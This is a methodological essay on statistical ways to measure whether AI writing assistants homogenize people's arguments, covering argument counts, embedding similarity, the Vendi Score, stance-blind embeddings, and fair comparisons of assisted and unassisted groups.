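An accumulation curve shows how many different arguments a researcher has found after reading one essay, two essays and so on. Since the curve depends on the order of reading, researchers average over all possible orders. Reading the averaged curve at a smaller number of essays is called rarefaction, a technique that ecologists use to compare the numbers of species in samples of different sizes. The expected number of different arguments in n essays, chosen at random from N, is

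E[S_n] = Σ_k [1 − C(N − N_k, n) / C(N, n)]

where N_k is the number of essays that make argument k. After five essays, the evenly divided group in the table has on average 3.9 different arguments and the group with one dominant argument has 3.0. After ten, both have five.

The slope of the curve shows how many new arguments each additional essay adds. The tenth essay adds none in the evenly divided group, because someone else has already made its argument. In the group with one dominant argument, it adds 0.4 arguments on average. This equals the full-size unique rate, because the last essay adds a new argument only if nobody else made it. A high unique rate therefore indicates that the writers were varied and that the researcher has probably not found all the arguments such writers would make.

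Wright and colleagues point out that comparing groups of equal size can understate how much they differ. If one population has five equally common arguments and another has 50, a sample of 60 essays from the first will almost certainly contain all five, but a sample of 60 from the second will contain only about 35. The second population has ten times as many arguments, but its sample contains only about seven times as many.

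Wright and colleagues therefore compare samples with equal coverage. Coverage here means the share of all the claims a source would make that belong to types already in the sample. They estimate it as

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

where n is the number of claims, f₁ the number of types that occur once and f₂ the number that occur twice. For the group of ten with one dominant argument, f₁ is 4 and f₂ is 0, so the estimated coverage is 0.6. In the example with 60 essays, coverage is about 70% for the population with 50 arguments. The other sample reaches 70% after only five or six essays, when it contains about 3.5 arguments, and the ratio is again ten to one. The price is that the researcher sets aside most of the smaller population's essays. Equal size is enough to prevent the false collapse described above, but equal coverage gives a better estimate of how large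 a real difference is.

After matching coverage, Wright and colleagues calculate the effective number of claims, which they call Hill-Shannon diversity. They report averages of 2,621 per topic for GPT-5 and 3,110 for the top web search results. The numbers are large partly because each claim is a small unit and each model answered 200 prompts per topic. The counts also include plain facts about subjects such as the Berlin Wall and K-pop, so they measure the variety of information. A group could give fewer different reasons for a policy while still citing many different facts.

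### Comparing with a set of human arguments

Two groups can have equally varied arguments and share none of them. To detect this, Kim and colleagues calculate the share of distinct human main arguments that at least one generated essay substantially matches. They also calculate the share of generated arguments that match a human one. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, one human writer called for better education about hand washing, and four of the five models made a similar argument when asked for varied essays. Another writer argued that rigid rule-following in suburban life is futile, and only one model came close to that argument.

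This measure depends heavily on the reference set. The New York Times debates in the study had about five human writers each, so an argument that "no human raised" is only one that those few writers didn't raise, and other people might well have made it.

This measure also needs a human benchmark. Kim and colleagues report that a typical model, asked for as many varied essays as there were human writers, matched 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments. In the same debates, about 62% of human main arguments had no match among the other human writers, so those writers matched only about 38%. The two figures measure slightly different things, and broad arguments may be easier to match than narrow ones. Even so, the figures give no reason to think that a second small group of people would have matched more than the models did. Recruiting such a group would be the best way to find out.

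### How well researchers have checked the pipeline

In the study by Kim and colleagues, one author checked the extracted arguments against 30 human essays and found that all 30 main arguments were correct, all 134 sub-arguments were in the text and nothing substantial was missing. In another check of 50 sub-arguments, 47 corresponded directly to a passage and the other three were light paraphrases. This is good evidence that the extractor does not invent arguments. The check for missing arguments covered only human essays, so it doesn't show whether the extractor works equally well on AI-assisted prose.

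To test the matching, two authors independently labeled 100 pairs of main arguments. They agreed on the four-way label for 72% of pairs (kappa 0.61) and on whether the arguments matched for 90% (kappa 0.80). The LLM judge chose the same four-way label as one author for 69% of pairs and as the other for 63%, and it agreed with each of them on whether the arguments matched for 93%. People and models can usually tell whether two arguments substantially overlap, but are less consistent about how much. The strict count is therefore less reliable than the loose one, because it depends on separating equivalence from strong overlap. The check did not cover sub-arguments, for which the judge uses a different prompt.

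The unique rate can be less accurate than the 93% agreement on pairs suggests, because a single false match stops an argument from being counted as unique. If a judge wrongly matches 5% of pairs that are really different, and its mistakes are independent, each argument in a group of five different arguments has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of escaping a false match. In a group of 20, the chance is only 38%. Fixing m at five keeps this error the same for groups of different sizes. The error will still differ between groups if the judge makes false matches more often in one than in the other, as it might if assisted essays state their arguments more vaguely.

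The other two studies offer less support. Wright and colleagues used an LLM judge to rate their clusters, which scored 4.17 out of 5. The judge also estimated that about 14% of the unclustered claims it checked belonged in a cluster. They tested the judge against two human annotators, but the annotators' own ratings of cluster quality correlated at only 0.44, so that standard was uncertain. Padmakumar and He report no human check of their key points or clusters. Their main result held for both similarity measures and every threshold, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the matching, but all these tests used the same extracted key points.

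### What a count leaves out

A count treats every argument equally, whether the writer spends three paragraphs on it or half a sentence. Suppose ten unassisted pupils each develop a different reason for a phone ban, and ten assisted pupils all list the same ten reasons. Both groups make ten different arguments, but the assisted essays contain 100 arguments in total, so the share of different arguments is 0.1 for the assisted group and 1 for the unassisted group. The assisted essays don't vary in the reasons they give, yet a reader of any one of them sees ten reasons instead of one. Separating main arguments from sub-arguments, as Kim and colleagues do, recovers some of the information about how much weight writers give each argument.

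Counting different arguments also doesn't measure their quality, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A point that has little to do with the question is likely to be unique, and so to raise the count.

Counting arguments can also miss the role each one plays in an essay. One essay in the data of Padmakumar and He ends by asking parents not to worry too much about their teenagers' screen time. Its first extracted key point is that concerns about children's screen time are valid. The writer conceded this before arguing the other way, but the key point would match one from an essay that demanded strict limits. Kim and colleagues give a similar example from model-written essays about pedigree dogs. One essay condemned breeding to modern kennel club standards and another defended selective breeding, but both blamed standards of appearance for the dogs' health problems. The first essay used this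 argument to call the practice unethical, and the second to call for reform instead of abolition.

Finally, extractors rewrite the arguments they find. The writer of the screen-time essay complained that "cranky grandparents" grumble about life before mobile phones. In the list of key points, this became a statement that older generations often spend more time on their devices than teenagers, despite their complaints. The summary is fair, but it removes the wording and some of the detail. Standard phrasing helps researchers ignore style, but it can also make two arguments look alike when they differed in a specific example or an unusual framing. If unassisted essays contain more such details, extraction will remove more variety from them than from assisted essays, and the study will underestimate narrowing. Researchers could test for this by having people match a sample of arguments twice,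 once from the original passages and once from the extracted sentences, and checking whether extraction increases the number of matches more for one group than for the other.

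## Measuring how close texts lie to one another

To count arguments, a researcher has to decide which ones match. With embeddings, the researcher can skip that decision and measure how similar whole essays are, but the result is hard to interpret because similarity also depends on style and length.

### Cosine similarity and the homogenization score

An embedding is a vector, so one can picture it as an arrow with a length and a direction. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b depends only on the angle between them:

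cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of a · a. If two essays had the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product would be 24 and both lengths would be 5, so the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. Embeddings that point the same way have a similarity of 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. A similarity of −1 does not mean that two essays express opposite opinions, because no direction has to correspond to being for or against anything. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity.

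For an essay d in a group of n, the formula for the homogenization score of Padmakumar and He is

hom(d) = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ sim(d, d′)

The sum runs over all the other essays d′, and "sim" can be any measure of similarity between texts, such as cosine similarity. Suppose essays A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.4, and B and C 0.3. The scores are then 0.6 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.35 for C, which is the least like the others. The group's score is the average of these, 0.5, which equals the mean of the three pairwise similarities because each pair counts towards the scores of two essays.

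Similarity scores are comparable only when they come from the same embedding model. One model may give most pairs of essays on a topic a similarity near 0.3 and another a similarity near 0.8, so a score of 0.5 would be high under the first and low under the second.

### Distance from the group's centre

Another way to measure spread is to find the centre of the group and see how far the essays lie from it. Researchers can first scale every embedding to a length of 1, which doesn't change the angles between them. The centre m is the average of the n scaled embeddings. It has a length of 1 if all the embeddings point the same way, and is shorter if they point in different directions, because they partly cancel out.

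This approach turns out to contain the same information as mean similarity. The squared length of m is the average of all n² dot products, including those of each embedding with itself. These n products equal 1, and the other n(n − 1) average s̄, the mean pairwise similarity. So

|m|² = [n + n(n − 1)s̄] / n²

and therefore

s̄ = (n|m|² − 1) / (n − 1)

In the example with three essays, |m|² is 2/3, and the formula gives (3 × 2/3 − 1)/2, or 0.5, as before. The essays' mean squared distance from the centre is 1 − |m|². For two groups of the same size, the group with the higher mean similarity must therefore also have the smaller mean squared distance, so reporting both measures adds no further evidence.

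The two measures can disagree if the groups differ in size. Five essays with perpendicular embeddings have a mean squared distance of 0.8 from their centre, while for 20 such essays it is 0.95. The larger group seems more spread out, although the mean similarity is zero in both. Multiplying the mean squared distance by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of essays, gives 1 for both groups. The same correction removes the bias from a sample variance.

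The exact link holds only for mean squared distance. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 21 measures of spread. One takes the 90th percentile of the distances from the centre, so that a few unusual texts count for less. This measure can differ from mean similarity, but it discards information about the most unusual essays, which may matter most in a study of lost variety.

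### The Vendi Score

Ten essays can have the same average similarity whether they form two tight camps or lie at equal distances from one another. In *The Vendi Score* (2022), Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed a measure that distinguishes these cases. It applies an effective number to similarities, so it needs no list of categories.

The calculation starts with a table (a matrix) of the similarities between all n essays, with ones on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. This matrix has n eigenvalues, which sum to 1. With cosine similarity, each eigenvalue is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of n perpendicular directions. The Vendi Score treats the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n as if they were the shares of n categories and converts their entropy to an effective number:

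Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0, both eigenvalues are one half and the score is 2. If s is 1, they are 1 and 0 and the score is 1. If s is 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75. If s is 0.9, the score is about 1.22.

The table compares two groups of ten essays. The first group contains five copies of one essay and five copies of another, and the two essays have perpendicular embeddings. In the second group, every pair of essays has a similarity of 4/9.

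| Group of ten | Mean similarity | Vendi Score | Average distance to nearest essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps of identical essays | 0.44 | 2 | 0 |
| All pairs equally similar | 0.44 | 6 | 0.56 |

In *The Vendi Score*, a set of items that scores m is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items. Pasarkar and Dieng extended the method in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) to the other effective numbers, which differ in how much weight they give rare items.

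However, a Vendi Score of 2 does not mean that a group made two arguments. If an embedding model gave every pair of essays about school phones a similarity of 0.9 because they share a topic, ten essays with ten unrelated arguments would score only 1.65. The score also can't exceed the number of essays, so a fair comparison needs the same number of essays from each group.

Su and colleagues tested how well such measures work by building collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The collections differed in the number of topics, in how evenly the sentences covered them, or in how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each measure put the collections in the right order. They recommend against using mean pairwise distance, which did worse than the Vendi Score on all three kinds of difference. Graph entropy, which is based on how evenly each text's distances to the others are distributed,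 did best overall.

One likely reason for the poor result is that mean distance levels off as the number of topics grows. In a large collection spread evenly over k unrelated topics, it is about 1 − 1/k, which is 0.90 for ten topics and 0.98 for 50, whereas the Vendi Score would ideally rise from 10 to 50. But the benchmark used single sentences on many topics, while homogenization studies compare a few dozen essays on one question. The benchmark result is therefore a good reason to report a second measure alongside mean similarity, but a weaker reason to dismiss studies that reported only the mean.

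### How style alone can raise similarity

Suppose that ten unassisted writers make unrelated arguments about phones in schools, and that their essays' embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The mean cosine similarity is 0. An assistant then gives every essay the same measured tone and transitions without changing the arguments. This adds the same component to every embedding, with length 0.5 and perpendicular to all the originals. The dot product of any two embeddings rises from 0 to 0.5², or 0.25, and the squared length of each rises from 1 to 1.25. The similarity of every pair is now 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

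A reader could easily mistake a rise of that size for a serious loss of arguments. If five of the ten writers had switched to the same argument and nobody's style had changed, the mean similarity would have risen to 0.22. The Vendi Score separates the two cases better, since it falls from 10 to 8.8 when all the essays gain the shared style and to 4.5 when five writers switch to the same argument. In practice the difference will be less clear, because an assistant may affect some writers' style more than others'.

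Similarity can also rise when an assistant only removes things. Suppose each essay's embedding has a content component of length 1 and a component of length 0.5 for its writer's personal style, perpendicular to everything else. If the content components of any two essays have a similarity of 0.6, the measured similarity is 0.6/1.25, or 0.48. Light editing that removed the personal style would raise it to 0.6, even though the essays had gained no phrase or argument in common.

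Subtracting the group's average embedding from every essay would remove any style that all the essays share, but it would also remove any shared argument, which is what a study of homogenization is meant to detect.

The essays Padmakumar and He collected show how wording can converge. The phrase "keep up with the news" occurred 14 times in essays written with the feedback-tuned model and 6 times in unassisted ones. The most repeated five-word phrases in the assisted essays often reused words from the essay question, while those in the unassisted essays were more often generic, such as "but on the other hand". Two essays that repeat the question will be more alike even if they answer it differently.

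Measures based on shared words, such as Rouge-L, conflate form and content most directly, and would score Tevet and Berant's replies to the latecomer as varied. Embeddings are less tied to exact words, but what they capture depends on their training. When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding model trained to represent style, the measures of spread no longer tracked differences in what the sentences were about.

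### How length affects similarity

Longer essays can look more alike even if their sentences are just as different. One common way to embed a long text is to average the embeddings of its parts. Suppose that each sentence has a shared topic component with a squared length of 0.2 and a component of its own with a squared length of 0.8, perpendicular to those of all other sentences. In an average of k sentences, the topic component stays the same while the others partly cancel out, leaving a squared length of 0.8/k. The similarity of two essays with k sentences each is then

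0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/k)

This gives a similarity of 0.2 for essays of one sentence, 0.5 for four sentences and 0.8 for sixteen. An assistant that helped everyone write twenty sentences instead of sixteen would raise the similarity to 0.83 without making any sentence less original.

Not every embedding model averages in this way, so researchers need to check how length affects the one they use, for example by cutting some essays to different lengths and measuring them again. To control for length, they can compare only essays of similar length or cut all essays to the same number of sentences, though cutting may remove conclusions and late concessions. In the study by Padmakumar and He, essays written with the feedback-tuned model averaged 368 words and those written with the base model 381. The feedback-tuned group's essays were shorter but more homogeneous, so this kind of length effect can't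 explain the gap.

### Opposite positions can have similar embeddings

General-purpose embedding models learn to put texts about the same subject close together, so they can also put opposing views on that subject close together. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) measured this problem in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*. They took pairs of arguments from Kialo, a website where users post points for and against a claim, and compared the similarity scores of pairs that agreed with those of pairs that disagreed. With a widely used model, the two distributions of scores were almost identical, with a KL divergence of 0.004 (identical distributions have a divergence of zero). A much larger model had the same weakness.

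The team also searched 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress for those closest to "Abortion is healthcare". The closest matches included "abortion is NOT healthcare". Of the 129 tweets above the similarity threshold, 31 came from Republicans, although party is only a rough guide to what a tweet argues.

Newer models still have this problem. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three models a claim and an instruction to find arguments on one side of it. With the best model, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Ignoring the side would give 50% if the arguments about each claim were evenly divided. Deleting the word that specified the side changed that model's similarity scores between the query and wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. This was a search task, so the error rate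 doesn't carry over directly to comparisons between essays, but the results show how little an argument's side can affect its embedding.

Mean similarity between embeddings is a poor substitute for coding the position each text takes, because a study of homogenization that relies on it could miss a large change in positions. Suppose ten essays all discuss distraction, but five support a phone ban and five say the danger is exaggerated. If all five opponents changed sides, the group would lose one of its two positions, but the embeddings might hardly change. Mean similarity may also make ten supporters of a ban with ten different reasons look more varied than a group evenly divided over a single reason.

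### Separating arguments from style and position

One way to reduce the influence of style is to extract the arguments from each essay and embed those instead of the essay itself. Padmakumar and He joined each essay's key points into one text before comparing essays. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* instead had a model extract three to five key points from each essay and embedded every point separately. The mean similarity of the points was 0.735 for unassisted writers and 0.748 for those with one assistant. Mean distance, which is one minus similarity, was therefore about 5% lower with one assistant (0.252, compared with 0.265).

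A difference of 0.013 is hard to translate into shared arguments. Suppose that each essay has four points and that unrelated points have a similarity of 0.7. Two essays have 16 pairs of points between them, so if they shared one point word for word, their average similarity would rise by 0.3/16, or about 0.019. The reported difference could therefore mean that about 70% of pairs of essays gained an identical point, or that all the points became slightly closer in phrasing. The average also covers creative essays, whose key points are themes and story elements, and it includes pairs of points from the same essay. With 15 essays of four points each, about one pair in twenty comes from the same essay, so an assistant that made each essay more focused would raise the score a little.

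Ghafouri and colleagues found the near-overlap between agreeing and opposing pairs in single arguments, not long essays, so extraction does not help distinguish positions. They instead trained the model further to pull agreeing arguments together and push opposing ones apart. This raised the KL divergence from 0.004 to 0.44 on debates the model had not seen in training. The correlation between the model's similarity scores and human ratings of similarity in meaning fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80. When they retrained the whole model instead of a small added part, one version reached a divergence of 0.72, but its correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.71.

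Sparacino and colleagues found the same trade-off. Training reduced their best model's wrong-side results from 39.7% to 2%. But on another set of arguments, results that were on the requested side but about the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. They attribute this to models relying too heavily on words such as "supports" and "refutes". Such a model might rate assisted essays as more alike simply because they state their positions in standard phrases.

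Whole essays pose another difficulty because most contain several arguments, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn in their model's documentation that such texts may need further adjustments. The distance between two stance-aware embeddings also combines differences in position and argument in one number, so a group that became one-sided would look less varied even if its members kept all their different reasons. It may be simpler to code positions separately and then compare embeddings only among essays on the same side, if each side has enough essays.

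Researchers can estimate the effect of style with a paraphrase control. They rewrite the unassisted essays in the assistant's style, keep the arguments the same, and measure the similarity again. Suppose the similarity is 0.60 for the original unassisted essays, 0.67 after rewriting, and 0.68 for the assisted essays. Style would then account for 0.07 of the 0.08 difference.

This control can fail because the rewriting may change the arguments too. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a model was supposed to correct only grammar. The writer had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The model changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason. If rewriting also made the arguments more uniform, researchers using this control would wrongly attribute a real loss of variety to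 style. They therefore have to compare the arguments before and after rewriting, at least in a sample.

Finally, researchers can repeat the analysis with several embedding models. Su and colleagues found that with one model, mean pairwise distance responded weakly to both the number of topics and how evenly the sentences covered them. With a second model it responded reasonably well to both, and with a third it responded well only to evenness. A result that depends on one model is therefore doubtful. But agreement between models is not strong confirmation either, because they can share a weakness. If general-purpose models all give little weight to the position a text takes, adding a fourth will not reveal a change in position that the first three missed.

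### Why two-dimensional plots mislead

Studies often show embeddings as points on a flat plot, which can't preserve most of the distances between them, so judging spread by eye can be misleading. For example, ten essays with perpendicular embeddings are all equally far from one another, but at most three points on a flat surface can be. Any flat plot of the ten essays must therefore draw some pairs closer together than others.

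Plotting methods distort distances in different ways. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Abdulhai and colleagues used to plot essays before and after revision, keeps the two directions along which the embeddings vary most. Distances in the plot are never larger than those between the full embeddings, but two essays can look close even if they differ greatly in a direction the plot leaves out. For the ten essays with perpendicular embeddings, a two-dimensional PCA plot keeps only two-ninths of the variance.

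Other methods, such as t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to keep each point near its closest neighbors. They adjust for how crowded the points are, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. Both methods usually involve some randomness, so two runs on the same essays can produce different plots. If a researcher plots assisted and unassisted writers separately, the two plots will not share a scale.

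In the benchmark by Su and colleagues, the worst of the 21 measures was the area of the smallest convex outline around all the points in a two-dimensional UMAP plot. This may be partly because a few outlying points can determine the outline's area. But readers make a similar measurement when they judge a group's spread by the size of its cloud on a plot. Researchers should calculate spread from the full embeddings and use a plot, if at all, only to choose which essays to read.

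## Comparing assisted and unassisted groups fairly

Any two groups of essays will differ somewhat in spread, even if nobody used an assistant. Before attributing a difference to the assistant, researchers have to show that chance would rarely produce one so large and that the groups did not differ in some other way.

### Why pairs of essays are not independent

Ten essays make 45 pairs, and each essay belongs to nine of them, so replacing one unusual essay changes nine similarities at once. A test that treats the 45 similarities as separate observations will greatly understate the uncertainty.

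A simple model gives an idea of the size of the error. Suppose the similarity of essays i and j is

s_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij

where μ is the average similarity, a_i is how typical essay i is of the group, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to that pair. If these terms are independent, with variances σ_a² and σ_e², the mean similarity of n essays has the variance

4σ_a²/n + 2σ_e²/(n(n − 1))

If σ_a² = 1 and σ_e² = 2, each similarity has a variance of 4, and the mean similarity across all pairs of ten essays has a variance of 0.44. Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give a variance of 4/45, or about 0.09. That is a fifth of the correct value, so the standard error would be less than half its correct size.

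Giving each essay one homogenization score does not solve the problem, because an unusual essay lowers every other essay's score as well as its own. In the same example, treating the ten scores as independent gives a variance of about 0.10, which is still 4.5 times too small.

Padmakumar and He used t-tests that treat the scores as independent, and their topic-by-topic results look suspicious. With Rouge-L on key points, essays written with the feedback-tuned model differed from unassisted essays at the 5% level on five of ten topics. (Padmakumar and He count six, but one has a p-value of 0.17.) Essays written with the base model also differed on five topics, although that model had no significant effect overall. If the base model made no difference, a sound test would find a difference on about one topic in twenty. The base model may have made essays more similar on some topics and less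 similar on others, but standard errors that are too small would produce the same pattern.

### Testing by writer and by topic

One remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole writers. The researcher draws writers at random with replacement, takes all of each writer's essays, recalculates the measure and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the measure's standard error. Some writers will appear more than once in a draw, so the researcher should leave out pairs made of two copies of the same essay, which always have a similarity of 1.

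A confidence interval can be much too narrow if it treats submissions from the same person as independent. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined 712,930 submissions by 408 paid research participants and found AI assistance in 1.00% of them. Resampling participants gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.72% to 1.32%. Treating every submission as independent would have given about 0.98% to 1.02%, which is 13 times too narrow, because a few participants accounted for most of the assistance.

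Another remedy is the permutation test. If an assistant made no difference, it would not matter which writers had it, so researchers can repeatedly shuffle the labels "assisted" and "unassisted" among the writers and recalculate the difference in spread each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the one originally observed.

A test that shuffles essays between settings should follow the way the study assigned people. To test the share of different key points, Padmakumar and He shuffled individual essays between settings. But only 38 people wrote the 300 essays, and they worked in sessions of three essays, one in each setting and each on a different topic. A test closer to this design would swap setting labels only within a session and keep only the shuffles that leave ten essays per topic in each setting.

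The questions in a study are a sample, just as the writers are. Suppose an assistant raises mean similarity by 0.010 on average across all the questions a researcher might ask, and this effect has a standard deviation of 0.020 between questions. A study with ten questions then has a standard error of at least 0.0063, however many writers take part. With 100 questions, the minimum is 0.002. With only one question, like the one about money and happiness that Abdulhai and colleagues used, researchers cannot estimate how much the effect varies. Röttger and colleagues used 100 political propositions and checked their estimates of average effects with models that let both writers and propositions vary.

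The simplest way to account for differences between topics is to count each topic as one result. In Padmakumar and He's data, essays written with the feedback-tuned model had the highest median homogenization of the three settings on seven of ten topics. If the settings were equivalent, each would have a one-in-three chance of ranking first on any topic, and the chance of this one ranking first on seven or more would be about 2%. This calculation ignores that the same writers appear under several topics, but it does not depend on the doubtful standard errors, and it supports the study's main conclusion.

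### Assigning assistants and sorting users

When researchers randomly assign writers to work with or without an assistant, the two groups differ beforehand only by chance. Researchers lose that advantage if they later regroup the writers by how much they used the assistant.

Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to a model and had 45 write without one. They classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had the model generate less than 40% of their text. Their main results compare the other 27 with the 45 who had no access. The team set the dividing line before analyzing the results, so it could not choose one to suit them, but participants still determined their own group by how much they used the model. The paper cites a survey in which young people who struggled with writing were more likely than those who enjoyed it to adopt AI text wholesale.

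When writers choose how much to use an assistant, heavy users can differ from writers without access even if the assistant has no effect. Suppose half of all writers have little to say about a question. They rely heavily on an assistant if they have one, and 40% of them write neutral essays with or without it. The other half barely use it, and 10% of them write neutral essays either way. In the group without access, 25% will write neutral essays, compared with 40% of heavy users, a rate 60% higher.

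Researchers can avoid this by comparing everyone who had access to the assistant with everyone who did not, since both groups are 25% neutral. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. It dilutes any effect on heavy users, though, because it includes people who hardly used the assistant.

Researchers can undo the dilution if they are willing to assume that access made no difference to light users. The share of heavy users who would have taken a given position unassisted is then

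(q_none − (1 − h) q_light) / h

where h is the proportion of heavy users among those with access, and q_none and q_light are the shares taking that position among people without access and among light users. In the example this is (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.10)/0.5, or 0.40, which is the right answer. Repeating the calculation for every position gives a full set of shares, from which researchers can calculate entropy or variance. With only 27 heavy users, though, the result would be imprecise.

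Researchers can also randomize how people use an assistant. Röttger and colleagues chose at random how much of the writer's input the model received. Readers' ratings on 20 scales shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating of agreement, and by 4.8 when it rewrote a finished paragraph. Differences between heavy and light users can't explain that gap. However, every writer had finished a paragraph before seeing the model's version, so the design measures text the model inserts but not any influence on which ideas writers develop.

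Random assignment can also fail when people drop out. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, only 247 of 419 recruits passed an attention check and wrote two essays of sufficient length. The paper's test statistics for essay quality imply that about 120 of these wrote alone, 65 had one assistant and 60 had two. If the study assigned equal numbers to each condition, it kept about 85% of the unassisted writers and fewer than half of the others, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. If it assigned more people to write alone, the imbalance is harmless.

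### Who the unassisted writers are

Some people in an unassisted group may secretly use AI. The 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found covers all kinds of tasks on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The rate for essays could be higher, since assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. The team also had only ChatGPT histories, although most of the workers used other AI services too.

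Other estimates of AI use among online survey and crowd workers vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones with open-ended questions and suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They detected none among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked to avoid AI. They relied on signs such as copying and pasting, and could not confirm who had used a model. An earlier experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used a model to summarize texts. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder to do so, roughly halved the rate. The responses written with models were also more alike, so an unassisted group may already show some of the narrowing that the comparison is meant to measure.

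A study of skilled writers from similar backgrounds might find less convergence than one of the general public. Padmakumar and He's 38 writers were all native English speakers in the United States with experience of writing or copyediting. If such people already write alike, an assistant has less variety to remove. They may also need its help less. Röttger and colleagues found that assistance made writers who had seemed unconfident (at the 10th percentile) appear 18.3 points more confident, but made those at the 90th percentile appear only 2.6 points more confident.

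The opposite bias arises when the human texts come from a publication whose editors wanted a range of views, as with the newspaper debates that Kim and colleagues used. In the earlier example with ten equally common arguments, on average 66% of the writers in a random group of five made an argument that nobody else in the group made. An editor who commissions five different arguments raises this to 100%, and any group not selected this way, human or assisted, will look narrow by comparison.

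### From an experiment to a population

An experiment compares a group in which everyone had an assistant with one in which nobody did. In most real populations, some people use one and others don't. If a share p of writers uses the assistant, two texts picked at random from a large population are both assisted with probability p², both unassisted with probability (1 − p)², and one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). The mean similarity is therefore

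M(p) = p² s_AA + 2p(1 − p) s_AU + (1 − p)² s_UU

where s_AA is the mean similarity among assisted texts, s_UU that among unassisted texts, and s_AU that between an assisted text and an unassisted one.

The table uses s_AA = 0.748 and s_UU = 0.735, which *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* measured for key points. The two values of s_AU and the shares of users are invented.

| Share using the assistant | M if s_AU = 0.730 | M if s_AU = 0.740 |
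|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| 20% | 0.734 | 0.737 |
| 50% | 0.736 | 0.741 |
| 80% | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| 100% | 0.748 | 0.748 |

When s_AU is 0.730 and 20% of writers use the assistant, mean similarity across all pairs is 0.04 × 0.748 + 0.32 × 0.730 + 0.64 × 0.735, or 0.734. This is slightly below the 0.735 for a population with no assistant, so the population looks slightly more varied even though assisted writers resemble one another more than unassisted writers do. Mixed pairs make up 32% of the total and assisted pairs only 4%, so early in adoption the lower similarity between the groups affects the mean more than the higher similarity among assisted writers. Mean similarity rises back above 0.735 only when about 43% of writers use the assistant.

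This dip occurs whenever assisted texts are less similar to unassisted texts than unassisted texts are to each other, which might happen if the assistant had a distinctive style. The extra variety may then be only the difference between two ways of writing. Researchers should report the similarity within each group and between the two groups, because readers can't detect this from the total alone.

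Even without a dip, partial adoption hides narrowing. For cosine similarity in large groups, s_AA + s_UU − 2s_AU is the squared distance between the centres of the two groups, so it can't be negative. Therefore s_AU can't exceed the average of s_AA and s_UU, which is 0.7415 here. When a fifth of writers use the assistant, similarity across the population rises by at most a fifth as much as it would if everyone used it.

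Similar reasoning applies to positions. Suppose unassisted writers are again 45% for, 35% against and 20% neutral, while assisted writers are 20% for, 20% against and 60% neutral. The assisted writers' positions have lower entropy, at 1.37 bits compared with 1.51. But if a fifth of the population is assisted, the combined shares are 40%, 32% and 28%, and the combined entropy is 1.57 bits, which is higher than that of either group.

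The formula also applies when writers in an experiment secretly use AI. If 30% of the supposedly unassisted writers used the assistant, their group's measured similarity would be 0.734 with the lower value of s_AU and 0.738 with the higher one. The true gap of 0.013 would then appear as 0.014 or 0.010, so secret use can make the narrowing look larger or smaller than it is.

The people who first take up an assistant may differ from those who don't, in which case the similarities measured in a randomized experiment will not describe either group exactly. People also use assistants for only parts of a text. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a study of how far research abstracts reveal their authors' native languages, had one model rewrite every abstract. This weakened the traces more than the arrival of language models had. The paper treats the result as an upper bound on the effect of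 current practice, since not all authors use models and those who do probably use them selectively.

### Populations with several assistants

With several assistants, the same sum runs over every combination of groups:

M = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j s_ij

where p_i is the share of writers in group i, with unassisted writers as one of the groups, and s_ij is the mean similarity between a text from group i and one from group j.

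The figure of 0.748 is already a mixture of this kind, because the study randomly assigned either Claude or ChatGPT to each writer who had one assistant. If the two were equally common, about half the pairs of writers used different assistants. Suppose, with invented values that average 0.748, that mean similarity was 0.742 for those pairs and 0.754 for pairs that shared an assistant. If everyone used the same assistant, mean similarity would be 0.754. With K equally popular assistants, it would be 0.754/K + 0.742(1 − 1/K), which is 0.745 for four and 0.743 for ten. Adding more assistants of this kind could not bring it below 0.742, so the population would remain less varied than one with no assistants.

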